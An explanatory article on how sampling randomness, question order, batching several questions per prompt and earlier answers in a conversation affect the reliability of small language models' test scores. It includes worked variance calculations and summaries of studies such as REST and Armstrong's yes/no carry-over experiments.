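# Question order, repeated runs and the reliability of small-model test scores

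## What does a pass rate measure, and what can change between runs?

A language model is a program that continues text. People usually test how well it does a job by giving it a set of questions with known answers. The tester marks each reply right or wrong and reports the pass rate, which is the share of replies marked right. Public tests, called benchmarks, often have hundreds or thousands of questions. People who want a model for their own purposes tend to write much shorter tests, and many of them test small models, which have roughly ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer and fit on local hardware.

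A run is one pass of a model through the whole test. A second run on the same questions may give a different score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook, opens with an imagined case in which a colleague repeats yesterday's evaluation of ten models and the top two swap places, although nobody has changed the models. Some of this variation comes from how a model picks its words. Some may also come from the order of the questions or from small changes that the tester did not think of as changes.

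### From tokens to a success probability

A model writes in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It uses the text so far, called its context, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The context includes both the prompt and the model's own output, and all of it influences the next token (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

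Temperature, written T, controls how randomly the sampling step picks. The last layer of the model gives each token t a raw score z_t. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, write the probability of token t as

exp(z_t / T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_u / T) over all tokens u).

Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token is "12" with probability 0.6 and "14" with probability 0.4. Dividing the raw scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 0.36 to 0.16, so "12" comes up 69% of the time. At temperature 2 that falls to 55%. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead always takes the most likely token. Temperature 1 leaves the distribution as the model learned it, which is why *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) uses 0 and 1 as the two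 ends of its experiments.

If "12" is the right answer and the reply is a single token, the model gets this question right with probability 0.6 at temperature 1. For longer replies, the chance of a correct reply is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that the marking scheme accepts. This chance is called the question's success probability, written p_i for question i. It can be well below 1 even when every step is nearly certain to be correct. If a solution takes 30 steps, each correct 98% of the time, and a single error makes the final answer wrong, p_i is about 0.55.

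So the model has some probability of answering a question correctly, rather than a fixed result. Each repetition, meaning another answer to the same question with the same prompt and settings, is a fresh draw. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) therefore treats the number of correct answers over repeated attempts as a binomial count, like the number of heads from a biased coin. If the probability of a correct answer, p_i, is 0.7, the most likely count in ten repetitions is seven, but it occurs only 27% of the time.

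Some p_i are close to 0 or 1. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model pairs of yes/no questions and found the answers close to deterministic for 17 of 18 pairs. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter treats sampling noise on right-or-wrong items as usually minimal. This seems to conflict with *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, in which Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on many tests and typically found more noise from re-answering the questions than from the choice of questions. The kind of reply probably explains much of the difference, since a page of working can vary far more between samples than a forced single word.

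Setting the temperature to 0 removes the variation between runs, at least in principle, because every p_i becomes 0 or 1. But it can also change the expected score, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it unless temperature 0 is the setting one wants to study. For example, if a model's success probabilities on a true/false test are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 at temperature 1, its expected score is 67%. At temperature 0, it always gets the questions with probabilities above 1/2 right and the others wrong, so its score rises to 75% even though the model is no better.

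### Three ways to give a test

Whether one question can affect another depends on what the context contains when the model answers.

Most benchmarks put each question in its own call, as Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *REST*. A call is one request to the model. Each call starts with an empty context apart from any standing instructions, so question 7 can't influence the model's answer to question 8.

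A tester can also put all the questions in one prompt. Pan and colleagues build a stress test this way by joining several questions from existing benchmarks and adding an instruction to answer them one by one. All the questions are in the context before the model starts answering, so a later question can influence an earlier answer. Earlier answers can also influence later ones, because each finished answer stays in the context.

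In a conversation, the tester asks one question, waits for the answer, and then asks the next, while the whole exchange stays in the context. Each question and the model's reply can therefore affect later answers but not earlier ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studies the smallest version of this, two yes/no questions about the same thing. Armstrong fixes the model's first answer as Yes or No and measures how far the second one shifts.

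When questions share a prompt or a conversation, p_i can depend on the order in which they appear. Twenty questions have about 2.4 billion billion orderings, and the expected score may differ from one ordering to another. The order variance measures how much it differs. Questions sent in separate calls can't affect one another through the context, so the order variance from that source is zero. If a tester shuffles a list of questions, sends each in its own call and sees the score go from 45% to 55%, they should not attribute the change to the shuffling.

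### Questions, options and examples

Researchers use the word "order" for several things, which causes confusion. Question order is the sequence of the test questions. Survey researchers have long known that it affects people's answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang recounts, 50% of respondents rated Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked the same question about Al Gore first.

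Option order is the sequence of the choices A to D within a multiple-choice question. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffle these choices and change nothing else. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) studies option order in small local models. Example order is the sequence of the solved questions that many prompts begin with to show the model what to do. *Order Matters* (2025) studies example order and cites earlier work in which GPT-3, a large model from 2020, gained or lost tens of percentage points when only the sequence of examples changed.

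Most published work on order is about answer options and examples, though nobody seems to have made a count. Titles don't reliably show what a paper reorders. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) rearranges answer options, pairs of sentences and passages inside one prompt, but not the questions of a test. Kang and Armstrong come closer to studying question order, and both work with conversations.

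Options and examples are part of the prompt for a single question, so rearranging them can change p_i even when every question has its own call. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that reordering the choices could change how models ranked against each other. If the software reshuffles the options on each run, the prompt is different each time, so the runs are not strict repetitions. The same is true if the prompt's formatting or the rule that extracts the answer from the reply changes between runs, and Wang lists both as further sources of noise.

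### A test of 20 questions

A hypothetical test has 20 questions. The tester asks each one in its own call and keeps the prompt, options and temperature the same throughout. The questions' success probabilities average 0.50, so the expected pass rate is 50%.

A single answer scores 1 or 0, and its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). This is 0.25 when p_i is one half and zero when the model always or never gets the question right. The within-question variance is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the questions, which is 0.10 in this test. Many sets of probabilities would give that figure. For example, if the model always gets six questions right, always gets six wrong, and has a one-half chance of getting each of the other eight right, the average is 8 × 0.25 / 20 = 0.10.

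Because the calls are separate, the answers are independent and their variances add.

- Variance of the number of correct answers: 20 × 0.10 = 2.
- Variance of the score, which is that number divided by 20: 2 / 20² = 0.10 / 20 = 0.005.
- Standard deviation of the score: √0.005 ≈ 0.071, or about 7 percentage points.

One question is worth 5 points, so the typical swing is about one and a half questions. With the eight coin-flip questions, the model gets exactly ten questions right in 27% of runs. In another 29%, it scores 40% or lower, or 60% or higher, even though the questions are the same.

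The answer depends on the assumed figure of 0.10. If the model had a 50% chance of getting each of the 20 questions right, the standard deviation would be 11 points. Miller considers a case where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The within-question variance is then 1/6, which gives a standard deviation of 9 points on 20 questions. A model that never varied its answers would have a standard deviation of zero.

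### Two readings of the same score

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates. To calculate it, a tester has to decide which value the score is estimating, and there are two reasonable choices.

On the fixed-test reading, the score estimates the average success probability of only these 20 questions, and the standard error of one run is the 7 points just calculated. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so a run with 11 correct answers gives a score of 55% and an interval from 41% to 69%. Over many repeated studies, intervals built this way should cover the true value 95 times in 100. That rate is only approximate on such a short test, because the score can only move in steps of 5 points. With the eight coin-flip questions, the interval covers the true 50% in 93% of runs.

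On the new-questions reading, the 20 questions are a sample, and the score estimates how the model would do on all questions of this kind, which Miller calls the super-population. The score is still uncertain even if the model gives identical answers every time, because another 20 questions might have been easier or harder. The standard error is therefore larger, since it has to include the between-question variance, which reflects how much p_i differs from question to question.

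*New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions. Many evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to the announcement, this method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy. The choice of measure can change the result of a comparison, because two models may differ significantly on the fixed test but not on the wider population.

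Wang holds that the fixed-test reading is right only when people care about the particular questions, as in a driving theory test with a published question list, and that on most tests they care about the underlying ability. That seems correct for large public benchmarks, but private tests vary. Someone with a 20-question test can use the fixed-test reading if the questions are the 20 jobs the model will do every week, but needs the wider interval if they are made-up examples of work that might come in.

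On either reading, a single run can't show the within-question variance, because it gives only one mark per question. If the model answers a question correctly half the time and happens to get it right in that run, the question gets the same mark as one the model always gets right. The tester has to ask each question more than once to tell the two apart.

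## What happens when several questions share one prompt?

In the 20-question test above, each question had its own call. Putting several questions into one prompt is cheaper because the instructions appear only once. *Batch Prompting* (2023) introduced this method to save money. In its experiments, accuracy usually fell as more questions were added, and it dropped markedly at six questions per prompt on four of five datasets.

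Putting several questions in one prompt makes the expected score depend on their order, and it can also raise or lower that score in every order. Most of the studies below compare joined questions with separate calls, which doesn't test the effect of order.

### The REST stress test

Pan and colleagues tested 34 models, from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Each REST prompt joins a fixed number of consecutive questions. With five per prompt, the first prompt holds questions 1 to 5, the second 2 to 6, and the last few wrap round to the start of the benchmark. Every question appears five times, once in each position, so a low score can't come from hard questions happening to sit in bad positions.

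One of the models is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, it got 54.17% right when each question had its own prompt. With two to five questions per prompt, it averaged 16.53%. The table compares its accuracy for each number of questions per prompt with the score it would get if it solved the first question as well as it does alone and got all the others wrong.

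| Questions per prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy (%) | 54.2 | 35.0 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Accuracy if only the first question went well (%) | 54.2 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 10.8 |

With three or more questions, the model does worse than that, so neglect of the later questions can't be the whole explanation. Its answers to the first question must get worse too. Errors in extracting answers from the replies explain little of the decline. When Pan and colleagues used another model instead of a fixed rule to extract the answers, the average rose only to 18.32%.

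On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, the same model's score fell only slightly, from 89.49% on single questions to 87.83% with twelve per prompt. Scores can still drop sharply on easy questions, though. Nemotron-Nano-8B, another small reasoning model, fell from 91.36% to 18.71% on GSM8K but still scored 82.18% on the harder MATH500 with nine questions per prompt.

Larger models lost less on the whole, but they were not immune. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, dropped from 81.66% to 52.49% on AIME24.

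### Why accuracy falls

Accuracy was highest for the first questions in the prompt and declined at later positions. Pan and colleagues give three reasons. Models skip questions, sometimes answering only the first. Long reasoning on early questions uses up tokens needed for later ones. Reasoning about earlier problems can also interfere with work on the next one.

The mix of errors depends on the model. In DeepSeek-R1, the main errors were skipped questions and mistakes in reasoning, which together made up 42% of the degradation on AIME24. Its replies rarely hit the output limit or repeated themselves endlessly. In Light-R1-7B, a small model, those two problems accounted for 48.9%.

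The size of the token limit explains less than one might expect. When Pan and colleagues raised it from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average on AIME24 barely changed, going from 16.53% to 16.17%. Part of the reason may be that a reply stuck in a loop will fill any limit.

The length of the reasoning still seems to matter. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters both scored 83.4% on MATH500 with one question per prompt. With nine questions per prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 22.4%, while L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, which had been rewarded during training for keeping its reasoning short, scored 67.1%.

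Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, found that joining questions can even help. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 up to 15 questions at a time from the same dataset. Average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, and the reasoning per question fell from about 2,950 tokens to 710. Some of the gain arose because the models had run out of tokens before answering some questions when given them alone, and so got no marks for them. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain came from a single benchmark, where its score rose from 71% to 97%.

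The two studies disagree about DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With five questions per prompt, Pan and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 70% to 61%, while Srivastava and colleagues saw it rise from 80% to 84%. The rise is within the noise for 100 questions, but the difference in direction is still hard to explain. Srivastava and colleagues tested no small models, so their result is little evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model run at home would keep its accuracy.

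### Easy questions first

To test whether question order changes the overall score, Pan and colleagues sorted the questions within each prompt by difficulty, which they measured for the AIME problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's failure rate. Easy-first order consistently gave better overall accuracy than hard-first order, though the text doesn't say by how much. They suggest that a hard opening question sets off long, repetitive reasoning, while an easy one leads to shorter working that interferes less with later questions.

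Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, studied this under a tighter constraint, giving the model one budget of reasoning tokens for a whole mathematics exam. They built exams of 5, 10 and 20 questions and printed a point value beside each one. The prompt stated the budget and told the model to maximise its total points. The model could work in any order and skip questions. When the budget ran out, the researchers asked for the final answers in a separate turn.

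The seven models mostly worked through the questions from top to bottom. Fan and colleagues measured this with rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between a question's position and the order in which the model worked on it averaged 0.68. The models also tended to spend fewer tokens on later questions, with a correlation between position and tokens of −0.17 for 5 questions, −0.38 for 10 and −0.48 for 20. Point values had almost no influence on the order or the tokens spent.

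As a result, the models made no real attempt at many questions. Fan and colleagues counted a question as covered if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or came back to it. The five open models covered 80% of a 5-question exam but 40% of a 20-question one, or about eight questions. Telling the models to plan the budget raised coverage of the 20-question exam to 54%, but they still largely followed the printed order.

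In the most striking result, the two versions of DeepSeek-V4, both large models, scored an average of 16 and 19 points lower when hard questions came first instead of easy ones. The token cap contributed to this loss, as did the scoring scheme, which gave the easiest question in an exam 15 points and the hardest 1.

Suppose a five-question exam has evenly spaced difficulties, so that its questions are worth 15, 11, 8, 4 and 1 points, from easiest to hardest. The budget covers the three easiest questions or the two hardest, and the model solves every question it reaches. It earns 34 of 39 points (87%) if the easy questions come first and 5 points (13%) if the hard ones do. If all the questions were worth the same, the scores would be 60% and 40%. If there were no budget limit and the model solved all five, the order would make no difference.

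The open models lost little or nothing with hard questions first, even under the scoring that lowered DeepSeek-V4's results. With equal points, the two smallest did slightly better in that order. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6% against 16.3%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 15.4% against 13.9%. Such small differences may be noise, but they don't support a general rule that easy-first order helps small models. Qwen3-8B avoided a loss partly because it followed the printed order less closely when hard questions came first. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did follow the printed order, but its scores were too low under every order to fall much.

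A shared budget can also work better than separate ones. Fan and colleagues split the same number of tokens equally among separate calls, one for each question. Compared with these separate calls, the shared budget scored 2.6 points higher on average with 5 questions, almost the same with 10 and 5.0 points lower with 20.

### Short answers

Earlier studies of simple classification had found that combining questions did much less harm. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once*, tested 13 models on 18 benchmarks. On six classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, seven of the models averaged 75.5% with one text per prompt and 72.3% with several (up to 100). Errors showed no clear tendency to cluster at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt.

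*OverPrompt* (2023) reports even less variation. On each of four datasets, accuracy was identical across 100 random orderings of ten inputs. This is weak evidence, because ten inputs per dataset is very few and accuracy on two of the datasets was only 40% and 50%. A model that gave every input the same label would also get the same score in every order.

For reasoning problems, Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B. Both models did about as well on prompts with up to ten problems from one benchmark as on prompts with a single problem. When the problems came from different benchmarks, accuracy was below the expected level in 82% of the comparisons, by 13.5 points on average. A homemade test that mixes arithmetic, logic and general knowledge is closer to the mixed-benchmark case.

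Small models can also fail to follow the format. Wang and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XL five grammar questions at a time, and it returned only one answer per prompt, though it had scored 80.2% on single questions. When questions were grouped, the version of Llama-3 8B trained to follow instructions fell only from 80.5% to 79.4%, while the base version, which lacks that training, fell from 78.5% to 60.6%.

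Accuracy can also stay stable while many individual decisions change. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches and repeated the grading. They ran the models at temperature 0, which rules out sampling as a cause of any changes. When the task was to spot harmful comments or mark short student answers, 11 to 22% of the decisions changed. Trivial edits, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. Yet agreement with human labels was nearly the same as when each item was graded alone. On star ratings for reviews, a much clearer task, only 3 to 4% of decisions changed.

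Both findings can be true because gains and losses cancel. A model that gets 10 of 20 questions right in each of two orderings may have lost two questions and gained two others. The score is 50% both times, but four questions were marked differently. Studies that compare only average accuracy, including most of those on classification, would miss these changes. They matter to anyone who wants to know which questions the model can answer, though they may not matter to someone who only wants the total.

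The order of even simple items affects accuracy when the model must combine them into one answer. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave 15 models lists of 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels was more common. The items were easy to classify individually, and the true split was 55 to 45. Accuracy differed between the best and worst of seven arrangements by at least 40 points for every model, and by 67 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Models usually did best when the items with the majority label came first. Each arrangement was tested with only about 30 prompts per model, and picking the best and worst of seven afterwards exaggerates the gap. Chance could therefore produce a gap of about 25 points, but not one of 67.

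Order therefore seems to matter most when one answer draws on many items, and second most when questions that each need long working share one reply of limited length. It matters least for short, clear-cut questions with separate answers. Most homemade tests probably contain some of each, so a finding about film reviews is a poor guide to them.

### The 20 questions in one prompt

Suppose the tester now puts all 20 questions into one prompt, and the model works through them in order but never gets past the tenth. As before, if it reached them all, the model would always get six right, always get six wrong and have a 50% chance on each of the other eight. Questions it doesn't reach count as wrong.

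- Easy questions first: the model reaches the six sure ones and four coin-flip questions, so it expects 6 + 4 × 0.5 = 8 correct answers, or 40%.
- Hard questions first: it reaches the six hopeless ones and four coin-flip questions, so it expects 2 correct answers, or 10%.
- Average over all orderings: each question is within reach half the time, so the expected score is half of 50%, or 25%.

The two sorted orders are 30 points apart, but they are extreme cases. In a random ordering, the expected number of correct answers is the sum of p_i over ten questions drawn from the 20. The variance of this sum is 10 × (1 − 10/20) × S², where S² is the variance of the 20 success probabilities, calculated with 19 as the divisor.

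- S² = 12 × 0.5² / 19 ≈ 0.158.
- Variance of the expected number correct: 5 × 0.158 ≈ 0.79.
- Order variance of the score: 0.79 / 20² ≈ 0.0020, which is a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

Sampling noise adds to the variance from question order. On average, four coin-flip questions are within reach, which adds 4 × 0.25 / 20² = 0.0025. One run in a random ordering therefore has a variance of about 0.0045 and a standard deviation of 6.7 points, compared with 7 points for separate calls. A tester who looked only at the spread of the scores would notice nothing odd, although the expected score has halved and order now accounts for almost half of the variance.

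The order variance arises here because a late position lowers the success probability of some questions more than others. A question the model was certain to get right drops to zero, while one it had no chance of getting right is unaffected. If a late position lowered every question's success probability by the same amount, every ordering would have the same expected score and the order variance would be zero. A decline at later positions, like the one in REST, therefore doesn't by itself show that reordering the test will change its total.

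### Same position, same neighbours

A REST-style rotation would balance out the effect of position in this example. Starting the list at each of the 20 questions in turn gives 20 orderings, and each question is among the first ten in ten of them. The average expected score over the rotations is therefore exactly 25%.

But rotation hardly changes which questions are next to each other. Question 8 comes directly after question 7 in 19 of the 20 orderings. If question 7 contains a hint for question 8, or leads the model into a long and confused calculation, nearly every ordering includes that effect, so averaging over the orderings can't reveal it. The original REST prompts, with five questions each, have the same problem because question 7 appears only with questions 3 to 6 and 8 to 11, always in the same sequence.

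Xie and Alanwar found that the order of the other items in a batch affects small models' decisions about an item. They kept the item's position and the 24 other items the same, and changed mainly the order of those others. About 11% of decisions on the harm and grading tasks changed. The order of the other items explained more of the difference between batches than the item's own position did. Balancing position is therefore not enough on its own, and a later section describes designs that also vary which question follows which.

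The choice of items sharing a prompt had a smaller effect, but reordering can't remove it. Xie and Alanwar graded each batch in nine orders and took the majority decision for each item. Between two different sets of batches, 52 to 60% of the original disagreements remained. Under their model of the data, 42 to 45% would remain if the choice of neighbours had no lasting effect. Even a majority over 15 independent batches differed from the decision on the item alone in 8 to 18% of cases. Averaging over many orderings of a joined prompt therefore improves the estimate of the joined score, but not of the score with separate calls.

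Xie and Alanwar also edited the prompts and replies to find out what causes the effect. Replacing the neighbours' texts changed 9 to 26% of decisions, and replacing only the verdicts the model had already written changed 7 to 23%.

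## Do a model's earlier answers change its later ones?

In a conversation, a model's earlier answers stay in the context when it takes the next question, so they can affect its later ones. People's earlier answers can affect their later ones too. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* recounts a 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 people about Clinton and Gore, half of them in each order. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's fell from 68% to 60%. With about 500 people in each group, the standard error of each shift is roughly 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

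The two ratings moved towards each other, as they would if some people repeated their previous answer. Kang models this possibility. If 40% of respondents repeated their first answer and the rest judged the second man afresh, Gore would get 61% when rated second and Clinton 57%, which is very close to the poll. But the model doesn't fully explain the results, because it implies that 30% of people would rate the two men differently, and only 22% did.

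A researcher can write a language model's first answer into the conversation and test whether it changes the later ones, whereas a pollster can't choose a respondent's first answer.

### Inserting a Yes or a No

Armstrong did this with 22 open models, whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. There are six yes/no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. The six about chess are whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, and dangerous. Pairing the six questions in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs for each subject and 3,600 in all.

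The standing instructions tell the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The conversations with an inserted Yes and an inserted No differ in exactly one token, so any difference in the model's answer to the second question must come from that token.

Armstrong measures the difference in log-odds. The log-odds of Yes are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Yes to the probability of No. They are zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when Yes is more likely. For example, suppose the conversation begins with "Is chess a sport?" and the probability that the model then calls chess physically demanding is 0.6 after a Yes and 0.4 after a No.

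- Log-odds after Yes: ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.
- Log-odds after No: ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.405.
- Shift: 0.405 − (−0.405) = 0.81.

Here the probability of Yes rises by 20 points. If it had been 99% after an earlier No, the same shift of 0.81 in log-odds would have raised it only to 99.6%. A large effect in log-odds can therefore leave the answers almost unchanged when one answer is already very likely.

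The average absolute change in the probability of Yes was 0.71 for Qwen3-0.6B and between 0.06 and 0.22 for the other 21 models. The seven models above ten billion parameters all fell between 0.06 and 0.12. Small models were more variable, but some were as steady as the large ones, including Gemma-2-9B, which averaged 0.06.

Uncertainty explains part of the result for Qwen3-0.6B. When it answered each question separately, its confidence was below 90% for nearly every answer, which left room for its answers to shift. But Qwen2.5-0.5B also had low confidence most of the time, and its answers shifted by only 0.14.

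### Why the pull can go either way

The effect of a Yes on later answers varied by model. A Yes made another Yes more likely for every pair in Qwen3-0.6B, but for only 19% of pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and 12% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. In several other models, it did so for roughly half the pairs.

Some negative shifts make sense. For example, calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions can't explain all of the negative shifts, because every model had the same questions. The instructions also matter, since the share of pairs with a positive shift rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to be a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

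Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. At each token, a model computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later steps can use. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the list after a No from the list after a Yes, which gives a direction. The directions for different questions had a large part in common, so an earlier Yes or No changes the numbers in a similar way whether the question was about chess or lawyers.

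Armstrong tested whether this shared direction causes the effect by replacing each list's component along it with the average value from ordinary text. At most 17% of the shift then remained in any model. Replacing the component along a random direction instead left at least 75% of the shift in the models trained to follow instructions.

The direction of the pull seems to depend mainly on how the model uses the trace when it answers the later question. Armstrong pushed the models a fixed distance towards Yes along the shared direction. The next answer moved towards No for 0 to 21% of questions in three base models, and for 14 to 49% in their instruction-trained versions. The share was higher in the instruction-trained version of every pair, though three pairs is a small sample.

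Removing the direction isn't a practical fix for someone running a test, because it also changes many answers to questions asked on their own. Even with a gentler version that left the first token unchanged, Qwen3-4B kept its original answer to only 66% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 60%. Giving each question its own call is much simpler.

### Nearly certain answers can still flip

Armstrong compares a conversation containing a Yes with one containing a No. This comparison doesn't reflect how often a model would give either answer itself. Kang's pilot also inserts both possible first answers, but it comes closer to a natural conversation because it weights the two resulting conversations by how likely the model was to give each answer.

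Kang tested one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from real surveys, including what is evidently the Clinton–Gore pair. Three more swapped in other names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, and five were new. Kang classed 17 pairs as nearly deterministic because the model gave one option a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements.

A model can be nearly certain of one answer when a question comes first and nearly certain of the opposite one when it comes second. Kang's figures imply that moving a question to second place changed the probability of a given answer by an average of 24 percentage points for the 13 pairs with lettered options and 42 points for the five with plain Yes or No. On the Clinton–Gore pair, one politician's rating fell by 28 points and the other's rose by 46. Four pairs hardly changed, while one answer shifted by 99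 points. A tester who only repeated the conversation in the same order would keep getting the same answers and could easily conclude that the model was stable.

Some of these effects depend on which letter stands for which answer. For the 13 lettered pairs, the model had to reply A or B, and Kang ran each pair with the letters both ways round. On one pair, the model answered No to both questions in one order, whatever the letters. In the reverse order, it answered Yes to both with a probability of about 68% under one lettering and 9% under the other, so the order effect was very large in the first case and fairly small in the second.

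Kang wanted to test a prediction from quantum models of human judgement, that two answers disagree equally often whichever question comes first. Swapping the answer letters changed the result of this test for 4 of the 13 pairs. The pilot covered only one model and 18 pairs, so the averages above are a poor guide to other models. But it shows that a tester who sees an order effect with lettered answers should swap the letters before believing it.

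### Surveys in shuffled order

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight open models answer survey questions about affordable housing for themselves, and compared their answers with those of 843 Americans. The survey asked respondents to rate their support, from 1 to 4, for a project 2 miles from home and for one an eighth of a mile away. The two questions appeared in random order.

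The study's main measure was how much more support fell among homeowners than among renters when the project moved closer. The difference was 0.285 points among people, and Qwen 2.5 14B came closest, at 0.242. But that figure averages two question orders, each used in half of the sessions, and the order shifted the difference by 0.367 points. The difference must therefore have been about 0.06 with the nearby project first and 0.43 with the distant one first.

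Order clearly affected this measure in four of the eight models, by between 0.10 and 0.37 points. The estimated shift among people was 0.04 points, and the true shift could easily be zero. The models may be more sensitive to order than people are, but the human estimate is uncertain by about 0.2 points either way, and Cai and colleagues did not test the difference directly.

An average over both orders can also hide an effect. On average, Qwen 2.5 7B's support for the nearby project was only 0.03 points higher than for the distant one, but order changed that difference by 0.90 points. The model must have favoured the nearby project by about 0.48 points in one order and the distant one by about 0.42 in the other.

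Questionnaires on other subjects give mixed results. *CAPE* (2025) gave models personality tests in three orders, with the earlier exchanges still in the context. The profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) put a whole questionnaire about media use into a single call to Gemini. Shuffling the questions lowered the average error against a real survey only from 16.8 to 14.8 points, although some individual items moved by about as much as that average error.

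### From opinions to marks

Opinion questions have no right answer, so these shifts don't translate directly into a change in score. On a test question, a higher probability of Yes raises the success probability, p_i, if the right answer is Yes and lowers it by the same amount if the right answer is No.

Suppose carry-over adds 10 percentage points to the probability of Yes on every question of a 20-question true/false test. If ten statements are true and ten are false, the gains and losses cancel and the expected score doesn't change. If 14 are true and six are false, the expected score rises by (14 − 6) × 0.10 / 20 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Most of the models in Armstrong's study shifted some answers towards Yes and others towards No, so the gains and losses would cancel even more.

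There are other reasons not to treat Armstrong's 0.06 to 0.22 as the likely change in p_i. The paired questions concern the same subject, whereas neighbouring questions on a test are often unrelated. If a model would always answer Yes to "Is chess a sport?", a conversation in which it answers No occurs only in the experiment. Armstrong also notes that answers the model generates itself may affect it differently from inserted ones. The effect on a test could be smaller for these reasons, or larger if the model writes a page of working that stays in the context. The experiments show that one answer can change another, but testers still need evidence from questions with right answers.

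### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier turns in a long task. The more mistakes the record contained, the lower the model's accuracy at turn 100. This decline was in addition to the one caused by the length of the conversation. Larger models declined too, at least among those that answer without reasoning first. If the same happens on a test, hard questions at the beginning would lower the score more than hard questions at the end, because more questions would come after the resulting mistakes. But the turns in that experiment belonged to one long task, while the questions on a test are usually separate problems.

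Studies of repeated attempts at a single problem also find that mistakes persist. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions and found that more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated an error already in the context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B did much worse on an arithmetic puzzle after seeing a wrong draft, even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered in the same situation. A wrong answer to question 7 probably does less damage to question 8 than to a second attempt at question 7, but these studies don't test that.

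Switching tasks within a conversation can also reduce a model's performance. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested 15 such switches using five datasets and found that many significantly reduced performance. The models they tested are old now, but a homemade test that moves from arithmetic to grammar and back involves the same kind of switch.

Earlier material can also help. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) asked 14 models that process both images and text up to 16 factual questions about each image. Blocking a link between the image and the questions asked so far lowered accuracy from the second question onwards in all 14 models, by 1.6 points on average, and the loss was greatest for the last questions. The benefit came from earlier questions, not earlier answers. The researchers' own method improved accuracy by 1.3 to 1.8 points in each of three random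 orders. That suggests the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky order, but it doesn't show how much the score itself changes with the order.

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) came closer to measuring this by rearranging the turns of a dialogue before a question that required several pieces of information. The answers from Gemini Pro and Flash changed in 8.5 to 18.5% of cases. The researchers moved this result to an appendix because their scoring methods differed between datasets. Rearranging the evidence for one answer also differs from rearranging separate test questions.

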